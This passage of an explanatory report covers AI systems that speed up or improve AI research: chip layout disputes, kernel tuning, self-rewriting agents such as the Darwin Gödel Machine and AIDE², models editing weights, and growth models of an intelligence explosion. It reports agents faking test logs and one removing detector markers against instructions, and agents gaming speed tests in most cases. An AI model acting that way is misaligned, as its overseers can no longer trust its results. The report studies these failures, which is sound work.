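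Klarna's training became twice as fast, while Gemini's became 1% faster. The difference is probably due more to the code each company started with than to AlphaEvolve. Specialists had already tuned Gemini's training heavily, whereas a payments company has less reason to employ people solely for that work. Klarna's figure may also include changes to the model itself, since its quality improved.

### AlphaChip

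Google's earlier and more disputed attempt to improve its chips with AI began before language models could write useful code. Engineers divide a chip into blocks, each with large components, called macros, and huge numbers of tiny ones. The macros have to be placed carefully, because long wires slow down signals and waste power, and the layout won't work if too many wires need the same space.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) turned chip layout into a game, as DeepMind later did with matrix multiplication. The system, now called AlphaChip, places one macro at a time on a grid and learns by trial and error. It scores each layout with an estimate based on factors such as wire length and crowding, because working out the full wiring for every attempt would take too long. After 48 hours of training on 20 chip blocks, the network laid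 out each new block in under six hours.

Google's AlphaChip paper claimed layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The Register (2023) quoted this claim when it reported an early challenge from outside Google. The evidence came from five test blocks. AlphaChip's layouts came closest to meeting the timing requirements on all five, but the human layouts had less crowded horizontal wiring on four. Outsiders could not repeat most of the test because four of the five blocks were confidential Google designs.

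Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. It did no better than existing tools. Andrew Kahng had written a commentary to accompany the original paper in *Nature*. In September 2023 the journal withdrew the commentary and attached a warning to the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

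Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not tested their method as published. Their main objections were:

- **No practice.** The network had never seen a chip before each test. On Ariane, an open-source processor, an unpractised network needed 48 hours to approach what a practised one produced in 6.
- **Too little computing.** The test used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
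- **Training stopped early.** On at least three designs, the network was still improving or had become unstable when the run ended.
- **Old technology.** The public designs used older manufacturing processes, which have different wiring problems from modern chips.

They also described a blind test from May 2020, in which the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them. A panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Blinding makes this a much better test than the usual comparison. But Google's staff ran it on Google's blocks, and the software licences forbid publishing such comparisons, so nobody else can check the details.

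Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the San Diego results with an unpublished study from inside Google in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He argued that the 2021 paper had withheld critical steps and most of the data needed to reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues objected that Markov had not disclosed co-writing the unpublished study or working for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also said that *Nature* had run a second review and found little to correct. In September 2024 the journal removed its warning and published an addendum.

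The San Diego team then revised its study to address the objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* uses Google's released code, modern chip technology, and networks that had practised as well as ones that had not. It also completes the wiring of each layout before measuring it, which removes the doubt about whether the estimated score is a good guide. The table gives the total wire length for three public designs, with the commercial program set to 100, so lower is better:

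| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, best version tried | 115 | 144 | 109 |
| Simulated annealing, an older search method | 98 | 125 | 112 |
| Academic program | 127 | 116 | 110 |
| Commercial program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Human layout | 116 | 112 | 105 |

AlphaChip roughly matched the human layout on Ariane and did worse on the other two. It never beat the commercial program. This is the best public evidence, and it is not favourable to AlphaChip. However, Google's 20 practice blocks are not public, so the San Diego team could not test the version Google uses. The team lists the benefits of practice and the performance on larger designs as still unconfirmed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that people "cannot say the claims are wrong" but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks.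 The magazine asked Google for such results but did not get any.

Google has used AlphaChip for more blocks in each new TPU. It supplied 10 layouts for the v5e in 2020, 15 for the v5p in 2021 and 25 for Trillium in 2022. It also supplied 7 for Axion, a general-purpose processor. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip's v5e layouts had 3.2% shorter wires than the human experts' layouts. Wires are only part of the chip, so this doesn't make it 3.2% faster. The chip designer MediaTek has also adapted the method. But Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* notes that both companies use it for a limited set of blocks and people still do most of the work.

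Google's use of AlphaChip is strong evidence that its layouts are good enough for expensive chips. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust it, even when it was already beating the experts. But Google's use of it doesn't show whether a commercial program would have done as well with less effort. That question matters more for AI progress, because if a commercial program could have produced an equally good TPU, AlphaChip did almost nothing to make training cheaper.

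### Anthropic's training-code task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

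A 52-fold speed-up means that about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, of which 2 are essential calculation and the rest is waste, such as idle time or needless copying. Removing all the waste makes it 50 times faster. If engineers have already cut the program to 3 seconds, removing the remaining waste makes it only 1.5 times faster. The same skill can therefore produce very different speed-ups, depending on how much waste the program contained at the start.

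A trick that works on a small test program may not help production code, which has usually been through years of such tuning and has to run on thousands of chips that exchange data and sometimes fail. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparison between models more informative, because they all started from the same code. By that measure, Claude improved a great deal in under a year.

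The comparison with people is less clear. Four to eight hours is a short time for this kind of work, and a researcher with several months would get well past a 4-fold speed-up. People stayed far ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in the small-model training contest, but Mythos Preview is a newer model and the task was different, so it might do better. An outside check on the 52-fold figure would also help, since a separate test exposed the AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups.

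### More experiments, up to a limit

Cheaper computing mainly helps researchers by letting them run more experiments for the same money. If the cost of each experiment falls by a fraction x, the same budget pays for 1/(1 − x) times as many. A 1% saving turns 100 experiments into 101, while a program that runs twice as fast turns them into 200. The larger gains are probably easier to find in research code than in the largest training runs. Researchers often write a program for one experiment and then throw it away, so nobody spends months tuning it. An AI system that can tune such a program in an hour makes the tuning worthwhile for the first time.

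The hardware limits how far tuning can go. A kernel has to do its calculations and move its data, so the shortest possible time is whichever of these is larger:

- the number of operations divided by the chip's top speed
- the amount of data moved divided by the speed of the memory

Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations and move 4 trillion bytes per second. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns by the usual method takes about 137 billion operations, or 137 microseconds at top speed. Moving the matrices takes about 25 microseconds if each number occupies two bytes and moves only once. The kernel therefore needs at least 137 microseconds. If the existing kernel takes 200 microseconds, a replacement written by a person or an AI can be at most about 1.5 times as fast.

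When a matrix is multiplied by a single column of numbers, which is closer to what happens when a language model writes one word at a time, moving the data would take longer than the calculation instead. The calculation would take about 0.03 microseconds and moving the data about 8, so a better way of calculating would save almost nothing. Engineers reduce the data movement per request by processing many users' requests together, so that the chip loads the matrix once and uses it many times.

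Scheduling has a similar limit. A better rule can put idle capacity to use, but only until every machine is full.

Going beyond these limits means changing the calculation or the chip. A method with fewer multiplications reduces the number of operations, and storing numbers with fewer digits reduces the data to move, although it can make the model less accurate. A better chip raises the limits, but it often takes years to design, and then it has to be manufactured and powered. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve can shorten parts of the design work, but not the months it takes to manufacture a chip. Anthropic says that chip manufacturing, the electricity grid and the connections between chips could hold back AI progress, however capable the models become.

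## Research agents that improve themselves or train other models

A research agent is a program, so an AI system can try to improve it, as AlphaEvolve improved Google's kernels. A faster kernel only saves computing time, but a better research agent could make better improvements, including to itself. Since 2025, several groups have announced such systems. Most of their experiments show that an agent got better at some task. Showing that it got better at improving agents is much harder.

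### How to test for recursion

Suppose agent A rewrites its own code and the result is agent B. If B then solves more programming problems than A, that is ordinary improvement. To check for recursion, give A and B the same program to improve and the same budget, and compare how much each one gains. If G(X, P, c) is the average gain when agent X works on program P with budget c, the improvement is recursive when

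G(B, P, c) > G(A, P, c)

A fair comparison of two research agents, A and B, has to start both from the same program because the easiest improvements usually come first. If A raised a program's score by 10 points and B then raised it by another 5, B might still be the better agent working on a harder problem. Each agent also needs several tries, since a single search can do well by luck.

Which part of the agent changes also matters. A research agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and rules for what to try next. A better harness gets better results from the same model, while a change to the weights alters the model itself. As Chen and colleagues point out, agents can read and edit a harness directly, so most systems that rewrite themselves change the harness. EURISKO was an early example, but its attempts to change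 its own control code only produced bugs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are hardly ever possible for real software. In May 2025 Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia announced a system that replaces the proof with a test. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the loop:

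1. **Archive.** The system keeps a growing collection of coding agents, beginning with a single one.
2. **Self-edit.** It picks an agent from the archive, not always the best. The agent reads its own Python code and changes it, for example by adding a tool.
3. **Benchmark.** The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
4. **Keep.** The new agent joins the archive, so that later rounds can build on it.

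The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, a step that checks an edit before submitting it, and a record of earlier attempts and why they failed. Some of the best agents descended from ones that had scored worse than their parents.

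All of these gains came from changes to the harness, while the language model stayed the same. A harness that the system developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another, developed only on Python problems, also did better in Rust, C++ and Go.

The researchers also ran a version in which the agent making the changes never improved. Sakana AI says this version did far worse, but its announcement doesn't give the score. The two versions differed only in whether that agent improved, so the comparison is close to the test for recursion, and it is the best evidence of recursion in any of these systems.

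This result is easier to get with coding agents than with research agents. An agent edits its own code by programming, and the benchmark also measures programming, so agents that score higher should also be better at editing themselves. Research also requires choosing experiments, and the agents that tackled two unpublished research questions did the engineering well but chose experiments poorly.

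The system also cheated. Some agents faked logs showing their code passing tests they had never run, and later took the logs as proof that the code worked. The researchers then asked the system to fix this and scored it with a detector that looked for special markers in the output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The researchers caught it because the archive records every change.

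### AIDE²

Weco AI, a company that sells a research agent, published a more ambitious experiment in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets a working program and edits it to raise a score until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. The tasks include training models, solving contest problems and improving other agents' harnesses. The agent sees only a public score while it works. It then submits its best solution, which the system grades on hidden data. The agent's grade is the average over all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier agents' code and grades, then rewrites the best agent. The system keeps the new version only if its grade is higher.

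Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more runs, AIDE² kept two and four rewrites.

The researchers then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. Higher is better in each row, and the numbers in the headings show which rewrite produced the agent:

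| Benchmark | Starting agent | Rewrite 47 | Rewrite 85 (final) | Weco's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent does much better than the starting agent on all four tests. It clearly beats Weco's product only on ALE-Bench, where the product did no better than the starting agent. Its differences from the product on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be chance. The weather result comes from one task with three attempts per agent, but it is striking because nothing in the run had involved weather or physics. Both improved agents found nearly the same solution every time, while the product found a comparable one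 at most once.

The agent's new methods were mostly familiar ones. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, whereas the final one chooses among five broad strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", mostly with a rule called UCB1 that dates from 2002. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of steps so far and n is how often the agent has tried that strategy. After 40 steps, a strategy with 4 tries gets a bonus of about 1.36 and one with 20 tries gets about 0.61, so the agent doesn't neglect the less familiar one. The final agent also gives its model a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, which made the prompts up to 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget can buy more attempts.

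Other changes had no effect. One new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the benchmark runs, it never changed the agent's choice. They say they don't know which parts of the final agent produce the gains.

They also measured how often the agents gamed a score. Each agent wrote kernels to do well on an isolated speed test, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. Out of 38 cases, the starting agent gamed the test in 21 (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%) and Weco's product in 15 (39%). The three-case difference between the final agent and the product is weak evidence, but the drop from the starting agent to the final agent is more convincing.

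### Did AIDE² get better at improving agents?

In the eight-day run, Weco's product did all the rewriting and remained unchanged throughout. The improved agents worked only on the inner tasks. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the last accepted rewrite, but by the stricter test the seven improvements are ordinary ones.

The team ran a version of the stricter test, which it calls the ignition test. The agent from rewrite 47 and Weco's product each ran the outer loop three times for 50 steps, always starting from the same code. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the product. Runs with the improved agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the product, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

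Three runs each could hardly have settled the question. Even the clearest possible win, with all three runs of the improved agent beating all three of the product, would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two were equally good. Srikanth and colleagues said more runs would have been too expensive.

The comparison also omits the starting agent, which was never run in the outer loop. The test therefore measures whether the improved agent can replace the product that Weco's engineers built, and it seems to do about as well. It doesn't show whether the rewrites made the agent better at making improvements.

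### Agents that train other models

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is much simpler. As Srikanth and colleagues describe it, an agent repeatedly edits one program and keeps each edit that improves the score. The agent doesn't change, so the process isn't recursive unless somebody uses the resulting model to run the next search.

Another system, A-Evolve-Training, post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and reached a score of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. A system that nearly matches people on a fixed task would be useful to any company that trains models. But the process would count as recursion only if the newly trained model took over the experiments and got better results in the next round than its predecessor could.

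A model can also prepare its own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) describes a language model that rewrote new information as training examples and chose some of the training settings. An ordinary training program then updated the model's weights. The model earned a reward when the updated version did better, so it learned to write more useful training material. This is closer to recursion than autoresearch is, because the training improves the model's skill at updating itself.

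### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to improve a model without training it. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and asked it to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could run Python code and test its edits on practice problems, but could not use gradients.

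*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra changed about 0.016% of the model's weights and raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The best attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting for a service to come back online.

Most of the gain came from fixing one fault. The original model repeated the same few lines until it ran out of space in 93% of its answers on MATH-500, and the edit reduced this to 33.1%. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains that each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total, and that the total shifts in a consistent direction when this model loops. Astra edited two layers so that they push the total the opposite way.

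Astra's edits helped much less on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. The MIT researchers concluded that editing could remove an obstacle to an ability the model already had, but could not add an ability it lacked.

Takehi predicted that language models will soon routinely optimize neural networks by reasoning about their weights. Several people who examined the Qwen edit thought it showed something more ordinary. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction. The instructions to Astra had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. Wang and colleagues do credit Astra with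 one clever choice, which was to work out the direction from short made-up examples of repetition. This worked substantially better than using the model's real answers.

Barry found that much of Astra's search amounted to solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, by trial and error. Two runs of ordinary software, about a minute each, did the same job and changed an eighth as many weights. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that, in an audit, changing only the model's settings recovered much of the lost performance. The repair seems real, but people already had easier ways to make it.

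The MIT team also gave Astra the raw weights of tiny networks as text, and Astra identified the game each had learned to play. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the announcement conflates this with the Qwen repair, for which Astra wrote programs instead of reading the numbers. Simon Willison describes getting similar results on the reading task with a much smaller model in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*.

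None of this is recursive, because the edited model doesn't go on to edit anything. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* also notes that the models Astra repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

### A model that edits its own weights

Two weeks later, a group led from the University of Illinois had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). The group gave the model its weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace with training tools switched off. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits before submitting one or withdrawing.

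In one session the model compared its internal numbers on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of space, and found the direction u in which they differed. It then weakened that direction in an early layer:

W → W − α·u·uᵀ·W

Here W is one of the layer's output matrices, uᵀ is u written as a row, and α is the fraction to remove, 0.05. If the layer would have added 10 units along u, it now adds 9.5, and what it adds in other directions stays the same. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

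The larger gains came after the researchers added a check on reserved practice problems before each submission. In eight sessions the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits:

| Session | Accuracy on the 490 problems | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% | 0.5 points, possibly chance |
| 2 | 61.3% | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 63.8% | 6.6 points |

The two larger gains are very unlikely to be chance, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and reported all eight sessions. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. This setting affects how quickly the layer's running memory fades. As in the MIT experiment, fewer answers then ran out of space.

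Fan and colleagues write that the model keeps getting better over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights and its edit replaced the previous one, so the gains don't build on one another. If the sessions were independent, three results would be in rising order by chance one time in six. The edited model was also never used as the editor, which the test for recursion requires.

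In a second experiment, the researchers used noise to overwrite eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model, which then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix, in which the largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and reduced the extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had also reduced values in 19 healthy matrices, and without those changes the copy's accuracy would have been 55.0%.

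Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits. The 4-billion-parameter model tried random changes to its own weights, which ruined its answers, and then withdrew them. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears only in larger models, but each smaller model had only one session per task, and the 27-billion-parameter model also failed in its first session on its own weights.

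The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, found no independent replication by November 26. The preprint had appeared only ten days earlier, so the lack of replication is weak evidence about whether the result will hold up.

### Where the gains level off

AIDE² made most of its progress early. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 47 attempts. On unseen benchmarks, the agent from attempt 47 already had nearly all of the final agent's gain on FML-Bench and scored slightly higher than the final agent on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. Only ALE-Bench showed a clear further gain. The ignition runs also ended at about 0.78, the same grade as the original run, whichever agent was in charge.

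One would expect this if the language model inside the agent limits what a harness can do. AIDE² used Gemini 3 Flash for every inner task, and no arrangement of prompts and memory will let a model solve problems beyond its ability. The weight edits may have a similar limit, because fixing looping can't bring further gains once the model has stopped looping.

Recursion would not remove such a limit. Suppose a system closes a fifth of the remaining gap to a fixed ceiling each round. After five rounds, it has closed 67% of the original gap. If the improver also gets 20% better each round, closing 20% of the remaining gap, then 24%, then 29% and so on, the total is 83%. The system approaches the ceiling sooner but can't pass it. The ignition test's possible speedup to the same final grade would fit this pattern if it is real.

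Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded improvement, in which a system works towards a fixed outside test, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the way it improves. Nearly all the papers they survey are about bounded improvement.

### What people supplied

The systems below score about 2 on the scale of human share. People chose the goal and the test, but the systems were free to change almost anything in the code or weights they were working on.

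| System | What it could change | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its harness | The language model, the benchmarks and the archive method |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's harness | Both language models, the tasks, the hidden data, the budgets and the agent that did the rewriting |
| MIT experiment | A smaller model's weights | The practice problems and a mention of looping |
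| Illinois experiment | Most of its own weights | The practice problems, a summary of how the model was failing and the final check |

In the Illinois experiment, the model was given a summary showing what share of its answers ran out of space and how often its finished answers were right. This provided some of the diagnosis in advance, and finding out that a model fails mostly by not stopping is a large part of fixing it.

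AIDE² did once change part of a test. The scoring program for one task crashed whenever a single case failed, and the final agent patched it so that the other cases still counted. This fixed a real fault, but an agent that can repair a scoring program may also be able to inflate its own score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers. People would still need to check such changes.

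The Illinois set-up would suit the full test for recursion. The sessions behind its largest gains took only a few hours each on one graphics processor, so a small laboratory could have the original model and the edited one each run dozens of sessions on the same starting weights. The best edit makes the model more likely to finish its answers, so the edited model might well be a more reliable editor too.

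## When inventions would make the next ones come faster

The self-improving research agents made most of their gains early and then levelled off. AI progress as a whole could speed up or slow down, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI adds to the research effort, which brings the next advance sooner, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later advances take more work. Economists have a standard model for comparing these effects, and several groups have recently applied it to AI.

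### A model of software growth

Let A stand for the level of software, meaning how efficiently it uses compute. If A doubles, the same AI performance takes half the compute. Let R stand for research effort and g for the growth rate of A. The economist Charles Jones published this model of technology in 1995:

g = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what the three constants mean:

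- θ (theta) is the productivity of research.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and are harder to coordinate.
- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of software halves the growth that the same effort produces.

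If the number of researchers stays fixed, A rises but R does not, so growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort equals C·A, where C is the compute available for running them. Putting this into the formula gives

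g = θ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With a fixed amount of compute, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If r is 1.25, a doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of software and therefore of the AI workforce, so the workforce grows by a larger factor than the effort did. It grows by a smaller factor if r is 0.8.

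Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ at 1, this factor is 0.87 when β is 0.8, and 1.19 when β is 1.25. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
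| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

After ten doublings, software is about 1,000 times as efficient in every column. In this model, the explosion Good predicted happens only if r is above 1.

When r is above 1, the doublings also get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, which is 7.7 years in the first column. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape, as usually happens in nature, though nobody knows at what point. The formula can still be a good guide to the steep part of the curve.

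Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no more able. He regards it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

The other limitation is that compute stays fixed, whereas today it grows quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5, larger investments by 2.5 and better algorithms by about 3, for a combined factor of about 11. Better algorithms therefore account for a little under half of the doublings in effective compute. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as they do now to keep AI progress at its current pace.

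### One-off gains and better research tools

An invention can improve software once, or it can make research more productive. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving lasts as long as Google uses the kernel, but it doesn't grow, and the kernel doesn't make Google's engineers better at finding the next improvement.

Suppose software efficiency doubles every year. An invention that makes software 10% more efficient puts progress ahead of schedule by about seven weeks, but only once. A tool that makes researchers 10% more productive puts progress ahead by about five more weeks each year, so it overtakes the first invention during the second year. In the formula, the first invention raises A and the second raises θ.

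A single research tool does not speed up progress forever. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the tool's yearly benefit shrinks. Lasting acceleration needs a series of such tools, each helping to produce the next, with gains large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AIDE² is the kind of invention that could start such a series, but the ignition test of its improved agent was inconclusive.

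Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again. This can happen when AI is good at improving only one part of a system, because the other parts soon become the limit, as they do when only one kernel in a training program gets faster.

A spurt can also end because there is nothing left to gain, as when a kernel already runs as fast as the chip allows. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. If so, AI may contribute most in the areas with the least room for improvement.

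### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure. They assume that software efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1.

Other published figures for software growth lead to very different answers. The table keeps research effort tripling every year and changes only the growth of software:

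| Growth in software efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 10 times | All stages of making a model | 2.1 |

Research effort is just as uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from a doubling to a tripling each year, and they count all employees, not just researchers. If total effort only doubled each year while software tripled, r would be about 1.6.

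The most cited estimates of r are above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r could well be high enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. The research organization Forethought then published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in which Davidson and Houlden simulate progress from the moment of full automation with compute held fixed. The outcome depends on assumptions about the initial speed-up, the value of r, how much extra workers help, and how far software is from its physical limits.

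Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about r.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Chan and Winter's colleagues on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

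In the example where r is 1.25 and the first doubling takes 12 months, software progress would take about seven years to reach ten times its starting pace. The timing therefore depends heavily on how far r is above 1 and how fast software is improving at the start.

Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Much of the debate also comes from a small group of people. Whitfill is one of Cunningham's co-authors, and Davidson and Eth are among Chan's.

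Another problem is that all the data come from years when compute was growing fast. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so some of the measured software progress might not have happened without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. With compute fixed, AI would then stop improving however good the algorithms became, and estimates of r from past data would be far too optimistic.

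But they also suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for other methods, and nobody knows how many there are.

### Steps that people still have to do

In the growth model above, AI does all the research. As long as people do part of it, that part limits the overall speed, just as the unchanged part of a program limits the benefit of a faster kernel. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the remaining 20% at their usual speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 + 80/10 = 28 days, or about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the project would take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

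When 95% of the work is automated, the same tenfold faster AI makes the project 6.9 times as fast, and even a much faster AI couldn't make it more than 20 times as fast. Automating the last few percent of the work therefore matters more than speeding up the AI further. That remainder could plausibly include choosing experiments and recognizing that an approach has failed, since agents did both badly when they worked on unpublished research questions.

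People who expect an explosion reply that the remaining 20% won't stay at 20%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model, in which better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If each 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by 0.5%, then one doubling of technology lowers the share from 20% to about 14% and raises the limit in the simple calculation from 5 to 7. After ten doublings, the share is 0.6% and the limit is 160.

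Whether the share falls like this is an open question. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research sets off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

A company can also move people from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which the simple calculation leaves out. This helps if many people can share the remaining work, but much less if that work consists of a few decisions that depend on one another.

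### Compute for experiments

Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least a few million top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't increase the number of chips available.

How much this limit matters depends on how well researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company minimizing its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. One input can largely replace the other when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

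A common formula combines experiment compute K and research labour L, here with equal weights:

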